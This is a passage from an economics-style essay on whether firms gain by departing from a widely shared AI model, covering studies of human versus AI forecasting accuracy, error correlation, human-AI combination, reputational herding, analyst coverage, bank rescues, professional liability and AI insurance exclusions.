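A firm that then replaces its AI with the independent person earns 0.101, while the other nine earn about 0.097 each. The second AI is therefore more profitable at first but loses its lead as more firms use it. The person's advantage lasts longer because two rivals can't employ the same person full-time.

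But the person now has to be right where both models fail, which is only 7% of cases, and these are likely to be hard for anyone. If the person is still right 60% of the time overall but gets less than about 48% of these cases right, the firm would do better to keep its AI.

### How accurate are people compared with AI?

The accuracy handicap varies a lot by task, and the best human forecasters have almost none. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots from a separate qualifying round. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

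The professionals won the spring round by 1.25 points per question and the summer round by 0.26, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither lead was statistically significant. A year before the spring round, they had led by 20 points. On this scale, if the professionals gave a 60% chance to something that happened, a 20-point lead means the bots gave it about 49%, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 59.8%. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot in the summer round.

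The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, saying that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. But it acknowledges that the sample is small, and the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Either way, superforecasters are among the best forecasters in the world, and an ordinary manager would probably do worse.

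Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat AI models in one recent test. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from two such markets in September 2026 and recorded what four search services returned for them every two days. Five AI models then made forecasts from those records. In their last forecasts before each event, the models gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 60–66% of questions, compared with 72% for the market price. Three of the five were cheaper, faster models rather than their makers' best. The market price also isn't purely human, since anyone can use a bot to trade.

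The market's lead came mostly from information the models lacked. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the forecasts that trailed the market most, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For example, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market put a 99% chance on more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. On ordinary bets about sports matches, the models were almost as good as the market.

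*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found that a prediction market beat a group of AI models, with about half their average squared error. According to the paper, other researchers had found AI groups equal to human ones because they compared AI with panels of generalists who each gave one answer, whereas market traders often know the subject, bet repeatedly and react to one another. This result is only limited support for human managers, because a single manager doesn't have a whole market's knowledge.

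AI has a clearer lead in choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made no difference. The 24 human experts could not use AI to choose experiments, and only the best human attempt on each problem counted. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

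In a race for a patent, researchers who chose their own experiments at that rate would usually finish second. But the problems gave quick feedback, which many business decisions don't. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how efficient people and models were, not whether they succeeded on different problems, so people could still find things that every AI model misses.

The best evidence on business decisions comes from Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to compare pairs drawn from 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and predict which project in each pair would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of pairs correctly, and the best investor about 60%.

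The managers did much better at picking the few projects that raised the most money. The five projects they collectively ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's five picks raised 50% as much, and five random projects would have raised 19%. Several models' picks raised between 83% and 89%. A venture fund, which earns most of its money from a few investments, could therefore have done nearly as well with the managers' combined judgement as with a leading model. But this result depended heavily on a handful of projects, and Csaszar and colleagues measured only money raised, not whether the businesses later succeeded.

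*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested longer-term planning by having AI models and two experienced finance professionals manage a simulated company's money. The professionals did far better. The company survived to the end in only 16% of the models' attempts, and five of the 11 models failed every time. But two people are a small sample, and the models date from early 2026 or before. AI agents now complete much longer tasks, so the professionals' lead may already have shrunk.

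### Do people's mistakes differ from AI's?

In the Kickstarter figures, a human expert's advantage over a second AI model depends on how independent the expert is of the model the rivals use. If the nine rivals in the contest use a model that is right 79% of the time, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, an independent expert who is right 60% of the time earns 0.173. A second model that is also right 79% of the time, and right on 45% of the first model's misses, earns 0.164. But if the expert is still right 60% of the time overall and on only 55% of those misses, the expert earns no more than the second model. A coin toss earns 0.145, so most of the expert's earnings come from not copying the rivals.

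The Kickstarter investors' rankings don't seem to have been fully independent of the models' rankings. If an investor and a model shared only some ability to predict the outcome, the correlation between their rankings would be roughly the product of their correlations with the outcome. For the best model, that product would be about 0.03 with the weakest investor and 0.33 with the strongest. The actual correlations between investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 projects, but they suggest that investors and models ranked some of the same unsuccessful projects highly.

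The models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found the correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, also compared those errors with human ones. It used 259 questions that Metaculus users had forecast and averaged the errors within each of five topics, such as technology and geopolitics. Before ChatGPT came out, people overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. For questions settled afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. These results seem to rule out people copying AI, but they are weak evidence because each correlation rests on only five data points, and the second on just 60 questions.

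If people and AI share biases, the human firm in the first example has little advantage. When a person who is right 60% of the time is right in only 40% of the cases the model gets wrong, the firm earns 0.096. That is well below the 0.117 earned with the second AI and barely above what each rival earns.

People also become less independent when they consult the same AI as their rivals. Suppose the person adopts the shared model's answer in a random half of cases. Their accuracy rises from 60% to 75% overall, but it halves to 30% on cases the model gets wrong. The firm's earnings fall from 0.114 to 0.102, though a manager who judged staff by accuracy alone would think the AI had helped.

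Some evidence suggests that consulting AI improves accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. But a person can become more accurate overall and still copy more of the assistant's mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also tested whether AI forecasts had influenced people outside the laboratory, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the AI models would later predict, but movement towards what actually happened explained nearly all of this shift. Beyond that, if the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved an estimated half a point towards it, with a margin of error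 from half a point away to one and a half points towards.

That is weak evidence that people stayed independent. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The second set of forecasts came from early 2023, when few people used AI for forecasting. Metaculus users are also more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot for advice. Managers who now use AI every day could easily be much more influenced by it.

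### Are people better at being different?

If several firms rely on people, their advantage also depends on whether those people differ from one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical error correlation of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters, far below the 0.77 between the three AI models. Two firms that rely on people would therefore compete for the same overlooked opportunities less often than two firms that rely on AI.

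Ballestero and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the experiment described at the start. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name 12 things, such as a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner of their own kind, and others had to avoid matching. People who succeeded could win a $1 bonus. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

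| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Avoid matching | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were far better than people at matching and far worse at avoiding it. Their explanations show that they usually understood the task. When they had to differ, most discussed choosing something obscure, but two copies of a model often chose the same obscure thing. Models trained to reason before answering did better. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time, compared with 93% for copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model.

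A randomising tool would close this gap. Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, which lowered the match rate to 12% for copies of one model and 4% for different models. The copies still matched fairly often because language models are bad at choosing randomly. If a simple program chose from a list of 100, two copies would match 1% of the time, less often than people did. Even with 12 possible answers, as when naming a month, they would match only 8% of the time.

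A lone firm might not need the program. When one copy picked from its list and the other answered normally, their answers matched only 4% of the time, about as often as two people's.

An employer can't find out by randomising which rejected applicants are good, though. The experiment also never paired a person with an AI model, so it didn't measure how often a firm where people decide would make the same choice as rivals that use AI.

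### Does it help to combine people and AI?

A firm can use people and AI together. But in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 earlier experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, perhaps because they could tell when to trust it.

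Those experiments used older AI, but Csaszar and colleagues found the same problem with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the Kickstarter projects had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. Combining it with the best investor's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67. Combining it with the ranking from a second strong model, GPT-5 Mini, raised the correlation to 0.77, although this gain could have been due to chance.

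One reason is that simple combinations give the weaker judge too much influence. Suppose that both make numerical estimates without a consistent bias, and that a person's typical error is twice as large as the AI's. With the best possible weights, the person's estimate improves the result only if the correlation between their errors is less than

(the AI's typical error) / (the person's typical error)

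which is 0.5 here. If the correlation is 0.2, the best combination gives the person a weight of 14%, and its typical error is about 4% smaller than the AI's alone. If the firm gives both estimates equal weight, the typical error is 20% larger. A firm could therefore have useful human judgement available and still make its decisions worse by splitting the difference.

Combining AI forecasts with market prices has had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did better than market prices on one set of questions, where adding the prices made its forecasts slightly worse. On another set, a combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight did better than either the AI or the market alone. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), combining the two also helped predict which words executives would use when presenting their company's results. But in Tao and colleagues'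 test, no combination did better than the market alone, even one that gave the market most of the weight.

As with ensembles of AI models, the most accurate partner isn't always the best one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) both describe forecasting research that found this. But adding too many weaker forecasters can make a team less accurate. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

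Occasional human intervention may work better than averaging for a firm that wants to be right when its rivals are wrong. Suppose the tenth firm uses the same model as its rivals, but an employee overrules it in 5% of cases and is right in 60% of those. The firm earns 0.118, slightly more than with the second AI in the first example.

The employee can be wrong most of the time and still help the firm. When rivals split the prize, a correct override wins all of it and a wrong one gives up only a tenth, so overriding is worthwhile if the employee is right more than 9% of the time. If a wrong choice also loses the firm as much as the prize is worth, the threshold rises to 35%. For decisions that rivals' choices don't affect, such as when to service a machine, the employee has to be right more than half the time.

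This arrangement works only if the employee can tell which decisions to overrule. If they overruled the model in a random 5% of cases and were right as often as before, only 0.3% of all decisions would be successful overrides, and the firm would earn about 0.091. None of the above studies of combinations measured how often people correctly overrule an AI model that competitors also rely on.

### Private knowledge or cheap accuracy?

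The best argument for human managers is that they know things the AI doesn't. A loan officer may have seen that an applicant's shop is always full, and a buyer may have heard that a supplier's best engineer is about to leave. In the album forecasts, even good models were wrong when the text they received left out the important facts.

But the firm could give the AI the same facts. If the loan officer writes down how many customers were in the shop, the AI can use it on every later application. The advantage would then come from having someone collect the information, not from having a person decide. A human decision-maker adds most when the knowledge is hard to write down, or when the right question depends on an earlier answer, as it often does in an interview.

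People can also refuse to follow a crowd. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, describes a case in which market expectations about the US central bank changed but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. It argues that an AI system tied to market prices has to move with them. However, a firm could leave market prices out of its AI system, and this is a single example that the company chose.

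Accountability may also give human managers an advantage. A manager whose pay or reputation depends on a loan has a reason to visit the borrower's shop or question accounts that look too tidy, and a court can hold that manager responsible. But accountability helps the firm compete only if it improves decisions, and a firm can also make someone responsible for an AI system's results.

However, AI evaluations cost much less than human ones. Suppose a human evaluation costs $300 and an AI evaluation $10, the same ratio as in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments. Even in the market where the second AI had already spread to half the firms, the independent person earned only 0.8% of the prize more than an AI would have. The prize would have to be worth more than about $37,000 to justify the extra $290. The extra expense could make sense for hiring an executive or buying a company, but not for most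 consumer loans.

A firm can also replace an AI system quickly. If too many rivals adopt the same system, the firm can test others on its past cases and switch within weeks, whereas finding and training new staff can take years. Each advantage from an AI system may therefore be short, but a firm that keeps looking for new systems could have several in a row.

For routine decisions, a firm that combines a less common AI system with information its rivals lack would more likely gain the advantage. Human managers have a better chance when each decision is valuable, cases are few, and much of the relevant knowledge comes from talking to people. Even then, they probably need to be nearly as accurate as the AI or know when to overrule it.

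### Making decisions or choosing what makes them?

A firm that mixes AI systems still needs someone to choose them, at least for now. That person may never look at an individual loan or applicant, but one good choice can improve thousands of decisions.

The spring forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Metaculus entered 65 bots, most of which used one standard prompt with different AI models. The best of them came 18th out of 173. Among the other bots' makers who answered a survey, the ten most successful all used recent OpenAI models that anybody could buy. Those models were newer than GPT-5.1, which the best standard bot used, and this may explain part of the makers' lead. But the standard bots that used GPT-5.2 did no better, so how the makers searched for information and combined forecasts may also have mattered. Less than a year earlier, a standard bot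 had come second out of 96, so good design seems to have become more important.

The advantage may not last. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, which suggests that a competitor wouldn't need large resources to catch up. The bot in 11th place combines several leading models and includes xAI's Grok specifically because Grok's errors differ from the others'. The bot's maker published its code, so any rival can now copy the idea.

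Tao and colleagues also found that where a model gets its information can matter more than which model is used. Changing the search service moved one model's average squared error by up to 0.043, while the four models they ranked differed by only 0.027. But most of the 0.043 change came from one poor service, and Metaculus found no clear difference between search services.

AI could also take over the work of choosing between AI systems, which involves running tests, interpreting the results and deciding what to test next, much like the work in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments. A firm might soon get better choices from an AI system than from its own experts where results come quickly, but people may keep the job for longer in areas such as hiring, where results take more time.

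Whether the advantage comes from human managers or from mixing AI systems matters for the worry in "Gradual Disempowerment". Competition gives firms a reason to keep people making decisions if they profit because their managers judge cases well. But if they profit because somebody chose an unusual mixture of AI systems, they need only a few people to make that choice and can still hand the other decisions to AI.

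## Why might firms conform even when differing would pay?

So far, we have assumed that firms choose whatever earns them the most. In practice, managers make the choice, and they have careers to protect. Owners care about their share price as well as their profits, and governments, courts and insurers can change how much a firm loses if it fails alone. Any of these could keep a firm on the shared model even if it would earn more by leaving.

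### Being wrong alone and being wrong together

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information. In a simplified version of their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project, which has an even chance of succeeding. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. Skilled managers have information that is right 80% of the time, and because they all see the same evidence, they are right or wrong together. Unskilled managers have information that is right only half the time.

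If both managers act on their own information, future employers can work out how likely the second one is to be skilled.

| Result | Chance that the second manager is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 65% |
| Only the second is right | 53% |
| Both are wrong | 46% |
| Only the second is wrong | 13% |

Making the same mistake as another manager does little harm to a manager's reputation, because even skilled managers sometimes get the same misleading evidence. But a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent, because two skilled managers would have agreed.

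Suppose the first manager invests, but the second has information against the project. Their information cancels out, so the project still has an even chance of success. Employers will on average put the chance that the second manager is skilled at 33% if the manager refuses to invest and 56% if the manager invests. If employers realise that the second manager always copies, they learn nothing from the decision and stay at 50%, which is still better for the manager than 33%.

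The firm's interest can be the opposite of its manager's. If the two firms competed for a prize of 1 and split it when both were right, the second firm would earn 0.5 on average if its manager dissented and 0.25 if its manager copied.

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about investors in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." That slightly overstates the case in this example, where a manager who succeeds alone still has a better reputation than one who fails along with everyone else. But Keynes thought that the boards and committees who oversee investors would take even an unconventional success as proof of rashness.

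Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required skilled managers to make the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, proved that herding usually doesn't require this. Suppose skilled managers' errors are independent, and the project has a 60% chance of success before anyone gets any information. If the first manager invests and the second has information against the project, the two signals cancel out and the chance is still 60%. The second manager wants to be right and therefore invests. Yet in the contest for a split prize, the firm would earn an average of 0.3 from copying and 0.4 from dissenting. A manager can therefore harm the firm by trying to be right as often as possible, even without wanting to share the blame.

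### What changes when the first decision comes from an AI model?

If every firm follows the shared model by default, a manager who also follows it leaves employers' estimate of the chance that he or she is skilled at 50%. If the manager overrules the model, and employers judge the decision by its result, that estimate rises to 62% after a success and falls to 29% after a failure. Overruling the model therefore helps the manager's reputation only if the decision has at least a 65% chance of being right. In the earlier contest against nine rivals on the same model, overruling it helped the firm if the decision had more than a 9% chance of being right. When the chance is between 9% and 65%, the manager has to choose between the firm's profits and a good reputation.

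Owners could narrow this gap by judging managers on the total their overrides earned rather than how many were right. But they would need a long record, because the lone firm in that contest would more likely than not go ten rounds without winning alone.

Established managers may be freer to differ. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with good reputations herd less, partly because one bad result harms them less. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes a similar pattern, in which well-regarded fund managers pay for their own information and poorly regarded ones copy. This doesn't fit easily with the earlier finding that the worst hedge funds also move towards unusual strategies, although their managers may have no reputation left to protect.

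The first of these models also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. If managers increasingly consult the same few AI models, their information will become more correlated, and worries about their careers could then lead them to make the same decisions even where they are free to disagree.

Some managers may also stay different for too long. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive because closing them would look bad. When a common shock forces some projects to close, many other managers close theirs too, since the shock will appear to be the cause. A manager whose unusual method was losing money might keep using it until firms that relied on the shared AI also had a bad year.

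### Do investors undervalue unusual companies?

A manager who is willing to be different still has to persuade investors. In *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox*, Litov, Moreton and Zenger (2012) studied companies listed in the United States between 1985 and 2007. They measured how unusual each of 7,630 companies was by how far its division of sales among lines of business differed from its industry's average (Zenger 2013, in *Strategy*).

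Companies with unusual strategies were worth more on average, but fewer analysts covered them. The analysts who did cover them followed fewer other companies, which suggests that unusual companies take more work to understand. Less coverage lowered their share prices, so investors paid only part of the premium that an unusual strategy deserved.

Zenger became interested in this because of a 1999 report on Monsanto, which then sold drugs, farm chemicals and genetically modified seeds. An analyst at the broker PaineWebber wrote that valuing the company properly required experts in all three industries, and that even coordinating their schedules took a lot of effort. The analyst concluded that Monsanto would probably have to change its structure.

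In *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy*, Benner and Zenger (2016) compare investors judging a company's strategy to used-car buyers, who won't pay full price for a good car if they can't recognise it. They argue that managers under pressure to raise the share price will choose strategies that outsiders can easily evaluate, even if those strategies are worth less in the long run. Such strategies are also easy for rivals to copy, so a company may have to choose between a strategy that investors understand and one that competitors can't imitate.

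However, the discount was smaller than the premium, so on average investors still rewarded unusual companies. The discount would deter only firms that expected a modest gain from differing, or whose managers needed a high share price soon. These averages may overstate the benefit of unusual strategies, because managers without a very good unusual strategy may have chosen an ordinary one.

The measure also covers what a company sells, not how it decides. A bank that replaced its AI model with loan officers would still sell loans, so it would look ordinary by this measure. Analysts would notice its higher wage bill, though, and could easily mistake an investment in better judgement for waste.

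### Rescues for firms that fail together

Banks have a further reason to take the same risks as other banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out in *Too many to fail* that when one bank fails, a healthy bank can take it over, but when many fail at once, few healthy buyers are left and the government's best option is to rescue some or all of them. A failing bank is therefore more likely to survive if many others fail at the same time.

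In the earlier example, two banks each had future business worth 20 and could earn 3 more by speculating, at a 10% risk of a fatal slump. Now suppose one bank is small and could take over only part of a failed rival's business, which would raise the value of its own future business from 20 to 35.

| What the small bank can expect if its rival speculates | No rescues | Rescue if both fail |
|---|---|---|
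| If it is cautious | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| If it speculates | 21 | 23 |

Rescues change the small bank's better choice from staying out of the crowd to joining it. A bank that could take over all of its rival's business, as in the original example, would expect 23 either way. This fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's finding that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd.

A government can't credibly promise never to rescue banks, but it may be able to choose which ones to help. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes supporting the banks that did best and closing or merging the worst. Each bank would then have a reason to outperform the others even in a crisis that hit them all.

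Government rescues of firms that fail together could spread beyond banking, though few governments would rescue ten employers that hired badly on the advice of one model. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, recommends in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that Congress prepare a federal backstop, like those for nuclear accidents and terrorism, for catastrophic AI losses that strike many firms together. If the backstop covered only shared failures, a firm whose own unusual system failed would pay for the damage itself, while firms using the common model would get help.

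### Does a standard AI tool protect a firm from blame?

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, set out its view of liability for harm from AI. According to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, the group thinks the duty of care can sometimes require a professional to use AI. A lawyer, architect or doctor could be liable for not using it if a competent colleague would have used it and the client suffered a foreseeable loss. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *NY Federal Judge Questions if Avoiding AI Could Be Malpractice* (2026) reports that federal judge Jesse Furman also expects that failing to use AI may one day count as malpractice.

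English courts judge professionals largely by what their peers do. Under the Bolam test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* notes that the practice must also be logically defensible. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says the test still applies to AI. A practice can pass even if only a respectable minority follows it, but a firm whose method nobody else uses might struggle to find an expert to defend it.

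A client also has to show that the firm's choice caused the loss. If the common model would have made the same mistake, declining to use it didn't cause the loss. An independent firm is at risk in the cases it gets wrong and the common model gets right, which were 36% of all cases in the first contest. In those cases the client can point out that every competitor would have given better advice. The law therefore adds to the penalty for being wrong alone, much as the labour market does.

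Doing what other firms do gives only partial protection against liability. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* warns that using an unsuitable tool, or failing to monitor it, may point to negligence, and that telling the client about it is no defence. Manufacturers get less protection than professionals. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* quotes an American ruling that a whole industry's inaction doesn't excuse a failure to adopt feasible safety measures.

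A firm usually can't pass the cost to its vendor either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of the model could recover at most 4% of the loss. Intellectual property claims are an exception.

These legal pressures are stronger for firms that rely only on people than for firms that use an unusual AI system, because a duty to use AI needn't be a duty to use the most popular model. They also matter mainly where a firm advises clients or treats patients. An employer generally has no legal duty to recognise applicants' talent, so the main legal risk in hiring is a discrimination claim, which a firm can face whether a person or a model made the decision.

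### Could insurance make it cheaper to be different?

Insurers have the opposite problem from governments, because they lose most when many clients fail together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients use one model that fails in 1% of years, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. A client with a different system adds to the expected cost but adds little to the loss in the worst year, so the insurer should be willing to charge it less.

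American insurers have mostly responded by seeking permission to exclude AI from coverage rather than by charging some users more than others. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. Many existing policies still cover AI, and at least one large insurer, AIG, had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

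Shared failures are one reason for these exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses, and the insurer Chubb warns its customers that AI may make losses more correlated. But insurers lack data on what a typical AI failure costs and can't see how their clients use AI, so they might have excluded it even if every client used a different model.

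The wording of an insurance exclusion determines which firms it favours. One from W. R. Berkley applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a firm with a rare AI system would lose its cover, and only a firm that decided without AI would keep it. Chubb's exclusion is narrower, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and applies to "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. It favours any firm with an uncommon system, whether people or machines make its decisions.

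Specialist insurance could lead firms to use the same AI tools. The reinsurer Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and covers its performance. If a tool is popular, an insurer can spread the cost of evaluating it over many clients. A firm with its own system might have to pay for the whole evaluation, just as an unusual company has to work harder to attract analysts.

Liability insurance covers claims that other people bring against a firm. It doesn't compensate a lender for missing good borrowers, so it has little effect on many of the mistakes a firm hopes to exploit by deciding differently.

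### Which firms are free to differ?

Some of these pressures make the advantage larger for the few firms that can resist them. In the ten-firm contest, the first firm to leave the shared model lost its lead once a second left. If career worries stop the other nine managers from leaving, the first firm can keep its lead for as long as the model repeats the same mistakes. Analysts' preference for familiar strategies similarly discourages imitators without reducing what an unusual firm earns from its customers.

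Rescues and lawsuits are different because they reduce what the firm itself can expect to earn by differing, even if its owners are patient. Reputation probably matters more than either in ordinary business decisions, because it affects any manager who might need another job, while rescues mostly concern banks and negligence claims mostly concern professionals.

A founder who controls most of the votes can more easily resist pressure to conform. Shareholders can't dismiss the founder for a mistake that other firms didn't make, and a low share price matters little unless the company needs to sell more shares. Private companies don't need coverage from stock analysts. In 2005, the privately owned Koch Industries bought Georgia-Pacific, which investors had found hard to value because of its mix of businesses. Zenger argues that the sale gave Georgia-Pacific more patient owners, and Koch also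 gained by buying it at a discount.

Private equity firms, which buy whole companies with outside investors' money, have some of the same freedom. Benner and Zenger call them a partial remedy. They own so much of each company that studying an unusual one closely is worth the effort, but they usually have to sell it within several years, and the next buyer may want something more familiar.

Partnerships vary more in how much pressure they face to conform. Partners who invest their own money can tolerate bad years that would make outside investors withdraw, and they know each other well enough to tell bad luck from bad judgement. But many partnerships are law or accounting firms, whose work the courts compare with that of their peers. Even if no analysts follow these firms, they may find it risky to be the only one in their field that doesn't use AI.

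The same freedom protects bad decisions. A founder whom nobody can remove may keep an unusual method for years after it has stopped working, and a private company has no share price whose fall would show its owners a problem. Privately owned firms may therefore be overrepresented among both the firms that profit from deciding differently and those that lose money by it.
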